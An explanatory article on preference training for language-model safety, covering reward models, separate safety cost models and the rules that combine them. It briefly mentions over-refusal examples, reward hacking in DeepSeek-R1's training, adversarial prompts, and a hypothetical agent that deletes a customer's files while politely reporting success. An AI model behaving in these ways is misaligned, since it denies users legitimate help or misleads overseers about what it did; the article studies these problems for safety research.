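# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback reliably make language models safer, and do separate safety reward models help?

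## What preference training is and what counts as a safety gain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements as a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form of the method to 2017, when researchers had people compare stretches of play by a program learning Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and it became famous in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

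Language models need preference training because pretraining teaches them only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may well continue with more quiz questions instead of answering. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that predicts web pages well can also produce instructions for making weapons, because some web pages contain them.

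RLHF is one kind of preference training, which covers every method that trains a model on comparisons of answers. Preference training is only one part of what developers now do after pretraining. Lambert also describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Leading models go through many rounds of these methods, so it is hard to attribute a released model's safety to any single stage.

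### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe is the one Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce such answers, token by token, for roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

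Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to collect preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers and a label for the better one. The labels are noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

The meaning of a label also depends on the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when grading the finished models. They chose this deliberately because deciding when a model should refuse a request raised design questions that they left for later. As a result, the best-known RLHF recipe trained its reward model on labels that did not prioritise the qualities its final evaluation ranked highest.

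The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs one number. To connect those numbers with people's choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, so the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

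This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a single score has no absolute meaning. This is a limitation for safety, because a reward model fitted to comparisons can rank two sets of bomb-making instructions without indicating that both are unacceptable. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) address this by also asking annotators whether each answer is safe and using those labels to make zero the border between safe and unsafe.

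In the last step the policy generates answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. No person reads the answers inside this loop. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer from the policy π, and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting policy. The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. For an answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as at the start, this log ratio is about 2.3. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

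The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data. Without the penalty, a policy could find strange text that scores highly but nobody would want, or collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The penalty's effect varies in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early account of the method, set the coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

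Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any given reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap in reward between answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Lambert notes that DPO often does this by lowering both probabilities, the rejected answer's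 by more, and that the freed probability may go to kinds of answer that the training data never covered.

### Helpful and harmless

Ouyang and colleagues define a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task, and a harmless model as one that does not cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people or the environment". Researchers have labelled harmlessness in quite different ways. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. They collected one dataset in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply, and another in which workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. Dai and colleagues gave annotators 14 categories of harm and counted an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A reported drop in harmful answers may therefore mean different things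 in different papers.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal consequences, which makes it the more harmless of the two. The other is more helpful because it gives a complete, well-organised answer. An annotator who has to choose one reply as better overall must decide for themselves how much weight to give each aim, and other annotators may weigh them differently. The reward model then learns from a mixture of these judgments.

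A refusal like "I can't answer that" is harmless but useless to the person who asked, and it is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues observe that such a reply is probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, since the model only has to recognise the type of request. They would have preferred a reply that explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. A harmless reply can therefore be useful, but training is likely to produce the useless refusal first.

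Models can also decline or evade requests that they could safely answer, which is called over-refusal. Lambert gives the example of a chat model that declined to tell a user how to "kill" (the ordinary term for stop) a Linux process, saying that it could not advise on harming living beings. Lambert points to the developers' guidelines for the training data and to deployment settings, such as the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins, rather than to RLHF as such.

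### How researchers measure safety

The simplest measure is the share of harmful replies. Testers send the model a list of prompts and count the replies that a judge, often another language model, labels harmful. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the wording of one such test, in which the judge model answers yes or no to whether a reply is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. This kind of count gives a rude remark the same weight as a working recipe for poison.

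Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because the answer depended too much on guesses about how someone would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

The bigger weakness appears with some made-up numbers. Take 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, and three imaginary models:

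| Model | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses selectively | 5% | 4% |

Judged by the middle column alone, the model that refuses everything is perfect and beats the only one of the three that anybody would want to use. The last column shows its high over-refusal rate, but the model that answers everything would get a perfect score on that measure. Each rate is of little use without the other. If a paper reports a fall in harmful answers but no over-refusal rate, readers can't tell whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

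A pairwise win rate avoids absolute judgements by having judges compare answers from two models and pick the better one, either overall or for safety alone. Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the same SFT baseline. Bai and colleagues converted win rates into Elo scores, the rating system from chess, on which a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points, or a 73% win rate. A win rate depends on the opponent. A model can win 73% of safety comparisons against a very unsafe baseline and still give harmful answers regularly, because judges must pick a winner even when both answers are harmful.

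Some papers report an average cost score instead. A cost model is a safety reward model (one that scores only safety) with its sign reversed, so higher scores mean more harm. Dai and colleagues train their policy to keep the average cost at or below a limit, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also define safety by the average. An average can hide badly harmful answers. If nine answers score −2 and the tenth scores +10, the mean is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, guard against this in their toxicity test by sampling five continuations of each prompt and keeping only the most toxic.

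For deliberate misuse, researchers count how often adversarial prompts succeed. These are prompts that a person wrote, or a program searched for, to get past the model's training. The success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the model, so a low rate against last year's attacks doesn't rule out a much higher one against a patient attacker with new ones. Here too, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

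All of these measures grade text. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, can do harm without writing anything objectionable. For example, it can delete a customer's files and politely report that the job is finished. To catch this, testers have to run the agent in a simulated or closely watched environment and check what it did. Even then, a low count of harmful actions is ambiguous, because an agent that is unable to complete a harmful task looks the same as one that declined it. Classic RLHF is also an awkward fit for such behaviour because, as Lambert describes it, each training episode consists of one prompt and one finished answer, with a single score.

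### Two questions, and the word "reliably"

Whether preference training makes models safer depends on which models are compared and what the preference labels record. A model after RLHF may look much safer than the raw pretrained model but no safer than the SFT model it started from, in which case the gain came from the example answers used in SFT. Li and colleagues therefore measure at all three stages. The labels matter because comparisons that record which answer people liked better overall may carry little information about which one was safe.

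A second question is whether a separate safety score works better than a combined one. Chittepu and colleagues say the usual practice is to train a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety, or to merge the outputs of two models by some rule of thumb. They build on an alternative from Dai and colleagues, which maximises helpfulness while keeping a separate harm score below a limit. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same base model, prompts and amount of labelling, and would measure safety at equal helpfulness. Without that last condition, the more cautious model would score as safer even if its training method were no better. Preference training could improve safety without a separate score helping much, because a combined reward might already deliver most of the available gain. Or general preference training might fail on safety where a dedicated score succeeds.

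One good result does not show that RLHF reliably makes models safer. Lambert warns that published RLHF findings are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings. Some of this noise comes from random choices in training, such as the order of the data and the answers that the policy samples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so repeating the run with other seeds shows how much of a gain was luck. Drawing new answers from the same finished model takes less compute, but it reveals only the noise in the measurement. Even that smaller noise can obscure an effect. If a test of 200 prompts finds 10% harmful answers before training and 7% after, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the drop.

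A reliable gain should also appear in more than one base model. Li and colleagues test Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, and report the spread over five runs. None of these models has more than about 7 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues caution that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

The gain should also hold when a different judge measures it. The least trustworthy judge is the reward or cost model used in training, because the policy has had thousands of chances to learn which outputs that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Ouyang and colleagues used labellers who had produced none of the training data, which is a better test, although those labellers came from the same vendors. The gain should also carry over to situations that the training prompts did not cover, such as long conversations, deliberate attacks,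 tool use, or later fine-tuning by a customer who has no interest in safety and wants the model to be good at something else.

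## How separate safety reward models are trained and combined with helpfulness

To train a separate safety reward model, developers have to collect new judgements that rate only safety. They also have to combine the safety and helpfulness scores into the single number that an algorithm such as PPO maximises, and they have done this in several quite different ways.

### Separate labels for help and harm

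In Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF method, annotators first check each answer individually against the 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. They then rank two answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This produces two datasets that contain the same pairs of answers with different labels. For the question about becoming a serial killer, annotators rank the detailed answer higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness, so they don't have to decide which consideration matters more.

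The 14 categories cover terrorism, child abuse, self-harm, weapons and drugs, but also lying, adult content and divisive political topics. An answer can therefore be labeled unsafe even if it would not help anyone cause harm. A model trained on these labels may learn to avoid political arguments as well as instructions for making explosives.

Annotators do not naturally separate the two criteria. After early talks with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues wrote two guides, one for the harm categories and one explaining how the two rankings differ. They tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. They also checked a sample of every finished batch and accepted the batch only if at least 90% of the sampled labels agreed with their own judgement. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means the cost model learns what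 one research team considers harmful.

The group later refined the scheme in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which used 19 harm categories and added three levels of severity. A minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. A moderate one usually breaks the law and calls for government or professional intervention, and a severe one does lasting damage to whole groups. These levels could let a cost model treat an insult differently from an attack plan, but in their RLHF experiments the group still gave the cost model only safe-or-unsafe labels. They used the severity levels to train a separate moderation filter. The dataset also includes labels for which annotators weighed helpfulness and safety together in a single choice, so that other researchers can train both combined and separate reward models on similar data.

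### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues train their helpfulness model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The loss for their cost model also uses the safe-or-unsafe labels. Write C for the cost score and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. If answer 1 is the more harmful of a pair, the loss is

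−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂)

The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two terms are small only when unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones score below zero.

The extra terms are needed because the ranking term depends only on the gap between the two scores, not on which side of zero they fall. Suppose both answers are unsafe and the model scores them −1 and −3. The order is right, so the ranking term is only 0.13, but both scores are on the safe side of zero, which adds 1.31 and 3.05 for a total of 4.49. If the model scores the same answers 3 and 1 instead, the ranking term is still 0.13, but the total drops to 0.49.

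The safe-or-unsafe terms still fit the Bradley-Terry model. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling a real answer unsafe then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one, which has probability σ(C) under the formula, where C is the real answer's cost. The imaginary answer doesn't need to be written because the calculation uses only its cost.

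Both models, like the policy, start from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The team ran the whole cycle three times, each time using fresh answers from the latest policy. From the second round on, researchers added prompts they had written to provoke the policy into unsafe replies.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety models for Llama 2-Chat on a much larger scale, using about 1.4 million comparisons that it collected. They split the models because a single model would have to pick the better answer and also tell hostile prompts from innocent ones, and the tension between helpfulness and safety might make it harder for one model to do both.

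Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different instructions, and told annotators to focus on adversarial prompts for safety. In Safe RLHF, annotators instead label the same pairs for both helpfulness and safety.

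For the safety comparisons, Meta also recorded which answers were safe. In 18% of the pairs the chosen answer was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. In Meta's data, the safer answer therefore always counts as the better one when only one answer is safe, whereas Safe RLHF's separate rankings allow the two to differ.

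Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. For the helpfulness model, it combined all of its helpfulness comparisons with an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and from open datasets. The safety model's training data was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta's own collection and from the harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues released at Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues found the helpfulness data especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because adversarial prompts provide little training in judging ordinary good answers.

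They also changed the ranking loss to make use of the four-step ratings:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a clear difference between the two responses. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Meta started both reward models from a version of the chat model, so that they would have the same information as the policy they score. A reward model with less information might give high scores to invented facts. Meta also collected new comparisons every week from the latest chat models, to keep the reward models accurate as the policy changed.

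### Judging one answer at a time

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a dataset of 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The safety model learned to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, judging one answer at a time. This is roughly equivalent to using the Safe RLHF loss without its ranking term. The score has a natural boundary between safe and unsafe, but the labels don't show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

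DeepSeek did use comparisons for helpfulness, judged by its earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3. The model assessed each pair four times with the answers in random order. The team averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives the user a final summary. The helpfulness reward model scores only the summary, while the safety reward model scores the reasoning as well. Dangerous instructions in the reasoning can therefore lower the reward even if the summary is a refusal.

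### Rules in place of overall judgements

Asking annotators whether an answer is harmful leaves a lot to personal judgement. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when annotators at OpenAI ranked replies to requests about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to people in other regions.

One remedy is to ask raters narrower questions. For Sparrow, a dialogue model presented in 2022, DeepMind wrote a list of rules in plain language and had human raters judge separately whether replies broke each one. DeepMind collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations, according to Mu and colleagues, and trained a second reward model to detect violations. This "rule-conditioned" model receives the text of a rule along with the conversation and estimates whether the reply breaks that rule, so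 one model can cover the whole list.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards method goes further by using a language model for most of the judging. It starts from a written policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal, used for requests such as those about methods of self-harm, also acknowledges the person's emotional state. The model should comply with all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

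The grader, itself a language model, then answers simple yes-or-no questions about a reply. Does it contain a short apology? Does it criticise the user's morals? Does it provide any of what the user asked for? The probability of "yes" for each question becomes a feature, φ. Further features combine these answers into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". Depending on the required response, there are between 18 and 23 features, and the total reward is

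helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model whose training data contains no unsafe requests. To find the weights w, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones (a lecture, say, or a sudden change of subject) and one with the forbidden content. The written policy already determines their order, so nobody has to rank them. For each pair the loss is

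max(0, 1 + reward(worse) − reward(better))

If the better reply leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and if it leads by 1 or more, the loss is zero. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. For the direct human labelling, researchers marked 518 replies to refine the grader's instructions.

Rules also make it easier to penalise needless refusals. When Mu and colleagues trained a comparison model on human safety rankings, the first version refused every harmless request in their test set. They traced this to the data, which contained too few examples of annotators ranking refusals of harmless requests low. In the rule-based version, refusing counts against a reply whenever the policy requires compliance. This only works if the system has sorted the prompt into the right category.

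### Fixed weighting

Once both scores exist, the simplest way to combine them is to subtract the cost at a constant rate:

reward = h − ν · cost

Here h is the helpfulness score and ν is the weight given to cost. At ν = 2, an answer needs two extra points of helpfulness to offset one extra point of cost. Dai and colleagues, who call this rule reward shaping, tried seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. The best value depends on how widely each model's scores are spread. Retraining either model can change that spread, so the old weight may then be far off.

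The cost model's zero point does not matter under fixed weighting. Adding 5 to every cost lowers every combined reward by 5ν, so the differences in reward between answers stay the same. Fixed weighting therefore works just as well with a cost model trained only on rankings.

OpenAI's rule-based reward is also a weighted sum, but Mu and colleagues fit the weights to a ranking of responses derived from the written policy, so nobody has to guess a single trade-off between helpfulness and safety. They refit the weights for each helpfulness model they use.

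### Llama 2's switch

For the PPO stage of Llama 2-Chat, Meta used only one of the two scores for any given answer:

- reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta had tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. The 0.15 threshold is meant to catch unsafe answers to the remaining prompts, but it catches only some of them. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it.

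Both scores lie between 0 and 1 at this point. Touvron and colleagues then apply the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the scores unbounded again, and "whiten" the result by rescaling it to a standard mean and spread. This makes training more stable and keeps the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, without changing which answer in a batch has the highest reward.

The switch uses only one score at a time, so it doesn't need a weight to trade safety against helpfulness. The drawback is that helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt. A curt refusal and a considerate one earn the same reward if the safety model gives them the same score. The reward also jumps at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16.

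DeepSeek-R1 uses a similar but simpler rule. Each general prompt belongs to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and the corresponding reward model supplies the preference reward. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions no threshold that would bring in the safety score for a prompt in the helpfulness set. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the reward model.

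### Safe RLHF's limit on average cost

Instead of choosing an exchange rate, Dai and colleagues choose how much harm to allow and let training find the rate. Ideally they would require every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, they put the limit on the average:

maximise the average of h, subject to (average cost + d) ≤ 0

The constant d makes the limit stricter. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the two later rounds, when the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

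To enforce the limit they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a weight on cost that changes during training. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score each answer for helpfulness and cost.
2. A running average of recent costs, plus d, gives the current violation J. If J is positive, the policy is over the limit.
3. PPO updates the policy to increase (h − λ · cost) / (1 + λ), with the usual KL penalty.
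4. The multiplier changes according to ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · J, where α sets the speed.

In the later rounds α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average is 2 points under the limit, λ falls to 0.92. Over many steps, the penalty grows if the policy keeps breaking the limit, and shrinks if it stays within the limit, so that helpfulness gets more weight. The change in ln λ is proportional to λ, so a small multiplier changes slowly. At λ = 0.1, the same violation of 2 points raises λ by less than 1%. If a policy becomes less safe after a long safe period, the penalty may therefore change little at first.

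Dividing by 1 + λ in the third step limits the overall size of the reward. At λ = 1 the two scores count equally, and at λ = 4 helpfulness counts for one fifth and cost for four fifths. The KL penalty would normally shrink along with the weight on helpfulness, so Dai and colleagues attach half of the penalty to each score, which keeps the penalty's weight the same for every λ.

At any single step, this is the same as fixed weighting with ν = λ, apart from the rescaling. But the zero point now matters because J is an absolute number. This is the practical reason for including the safe-or-unsafe terms in the loss.

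### OpenAI's product

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used in GPT-5. It was a response to a weakness in the company's earlier training, which taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The paper gives two requests for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the one in neutral engineering language in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The new training scores the answer instead. For safety-related prompts, the reward is

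reward = h · s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy for that type of content, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline violation. An answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a useless answer gets little reward even if it is perfectly safe.

OpenAI also changed its definition of helpfulness. An answer can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives. The policy can therefore increase its reward by writing better refusals. Under Llama 2's switch, by contrast, a better-explained refusal of a tagged prompt gets a higher reward only if the safety model scores it higher.

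Reinforcement learning can reward partial answers only if the model sometimes writes them. OpenAI therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. It also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the main test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but detailed instructions are not. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should still refuse.

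Multiplying helpfulness by the safety score s leaves no weight to tune, so the scale for s determines how strictly harm is treated. Suppose a borderline answer has helpfulness 0.9, and a fully compliant answer has helpfulness 0.6 and s = 1. If the grader gives the borderline answer a lenient 0.7 for safety, its reward is 0.63, which is higher than the compliant answer's 0.6. If the grader gives it 0.6 instead, its reward drops to 0.54, and the compliant answer has the higher reward.

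### Safety labels in DPO, and adjustment without training

DPO has no separate reward score to subtract from or multiply, but safety labels can change the pairs of answers it learns from. SafeDPO, as defined in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), swaps the order of a pair when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. It also adds a margin, so a safe answer has to beat an unsafe one by more than usual. *BSO* (2026) points out that this margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the underlying objective.

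In effect, SafeDPO prefers safe answers to unsafe ones and uses the original preferences only to choose between safe answers. It needs no separate cost model, but it can waste data. In a collection like Meta's safety comparisons, it would discard the 35% of pairs in which both answers were unsafe. *BSO* describes another variant, SACPO, which trains the policy first for helpfulness and then for safety.

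Constrained DPO is closer to Safe RLHF. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) score the stored answers with h − λ · cost, use those scores to generate new preference labels, and run DPO on them. They then check the average cost of the new policy's answers, adjust λ, and repeat. This method avoids PPO but still needs a trained reward model and cost model to score the answers before DPO starts.

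Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the safety score when it answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, LARA. It uses the same combined score, h − λ · cost, but sets λ once in advance. The language model writes several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, and the reward and cost models score them. LARA uses these scores to estimate the average cost at any given λ. This cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the value at which it meets the limit.

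The system can then write several answers to each new prompt and return the one with the highest combined score, a method called best-of-N sampling. The score can also guide the choice of each token, but the link between λ and the limit on average cost is then only approximate. In both cases, λ is set using the calibration prompts, so the limit may no longer hold if real users ask riskier questions. Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing a somewhat higher λ as a precaution.

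### One risky prompt under each rule

The scores in this example are invented. A developer has tagged a prompt as risky, and the policy can reply in three ways. Full compliance has helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.1. A flat refusal has helpfulness 0.2 and safety 1.0. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details has helpfulness 0.6 and safety 0.9. For fixed weighting, cost is 1 − safety. The table shows the reward for each reply, before any rescaling or KL penalty.

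| Rule | Full compliance | Flat refusal | Partial answer | Highest reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weighting, ν = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.58 | Full compliance |
| Fixed weighting, ν = 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Partial answer |
| Fixed weighting, ν = 5 | −3.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Flat refusal |
| Switch, prompt tagged | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Flat refusal |
| Switch, tag missed | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Partial answer |
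| Product | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.54 | Partial answer |

The same two reward models can train a policy to comply, refuse or give a partial answer, depending only on the rule that combines them. Under fixed weighting, the partial answer has the highest reward for any ν between 0.375 and 4. This range is wide, but it would be different for another prompt, and the same ν has to be used for every prompt.

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier, λ, along this same scale. If this were the only prompt and the limit on average cost were 0.2, λ would settle around 0.375, ignoring the KL penalty. At that value, full compliance and the partial answer earn the same reward. The most helpful policy within the limit would comply fully one time in eight and give the partial answer otherwise, for an average cost of 0.2.

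Under the switch, oddly, the partial answer wins only if the developer forgot to tag the prompt. If the prompt is tagged, the refusal wins because it scores slightly higher on safety, even though it scores much lower on helpfulness. If the tag is missing, the partial answer beats the refusal on helpfulness, and the 0.15 threshold keeps full compliance from receiving its helpfulness score of 0.9. But this depends on the safety model scoring the dangerous answer correctly. If it gave full compliance a safety score of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the partial answer would still win under the product and under fixed weighting with ν = 1, but under the switch with a missing tag, full compliance would receive 0.9 and win easily.

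## What the theory guarantees

Training makes high-reward answers more likely but does not eliminate the others. For a policy trained to its optimum, a formula gives exactly how likely the others remain.

### What the KL penalty leaves behind

The formula extends the one behind DPO to a reward that includes a cost. Chittepu and colleagues prove it in their work on LARA, the method that applies a safety score when the model answers. With helpfulness score r, cost c and weight λ, the optimum is

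π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r − λc) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The proof needs only one rearrangement. For any policy π, the penalised objective on a prompt equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the maximum.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one harmful and one safe, and the starting policy gives each half the time. The harmful answer scores 1 point higher in reward, because it is more helpful, and 3 points higher in cost. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds of the harmful answer fall from 1:1 to e^((1 − 3) / 0.5):1 = e^(−4):1, or about 1:55, a probability of 1.8%. A service that received a million such requests would give about 18,000 harmful answers. Someone who asked the question 50 times would have a 60% chance of getting at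 least one harmful answer.

The share depends heavily on the settings:

| Change to the example | Probability of the harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% |
| Cost weight λ = 2 | 0.005% |
| KL weight β = 2 | 27% |
| Harmful answer starts at 99% | 64% |
| No cost term (λ = 0) | 88% |

No finite setting brings the share to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The trained policy can still give any answer that the starting policy could give. The share also depends heavily on the starting policy. If a prompt makes the starting policy almost certain to comply, the share is 64% instead of 1.8% with the same scores. This is one reason the example answers in supervised fine-tuning can matter for safety even when RLHF follows.

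The last row is ordinary RLHF with a reward for helpfulness alone. It raises the probability of the harmful answer from 50% to 88%. According to the theory, whether RLHF makes a model safer or less safe depends on whether the reward falls when an answer is harmful, and by how much.

These guarantees describe the optimal policy. A real training run stops before reaching it, and a neural network can represent only some of the policies that the proof covers.

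### Safety compensation

Dai and colleagues originally aimed to limit the cost of every answer. One obstacle, as the formula shows, is that a finite λ never removes a harmful answer completely. They settled for limiting the average cost, which is a much weaker requirement.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10, which is very safe, and its answer to another has a cost of +5, which is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are harmful. They call a model "expected safe" if it meets the limit on average and "critically safe" if every answer has a cost of zero or less.

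A stricter limit is only a partial fix. This model would fail the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, but it would pass again if the safe answer scored −12.

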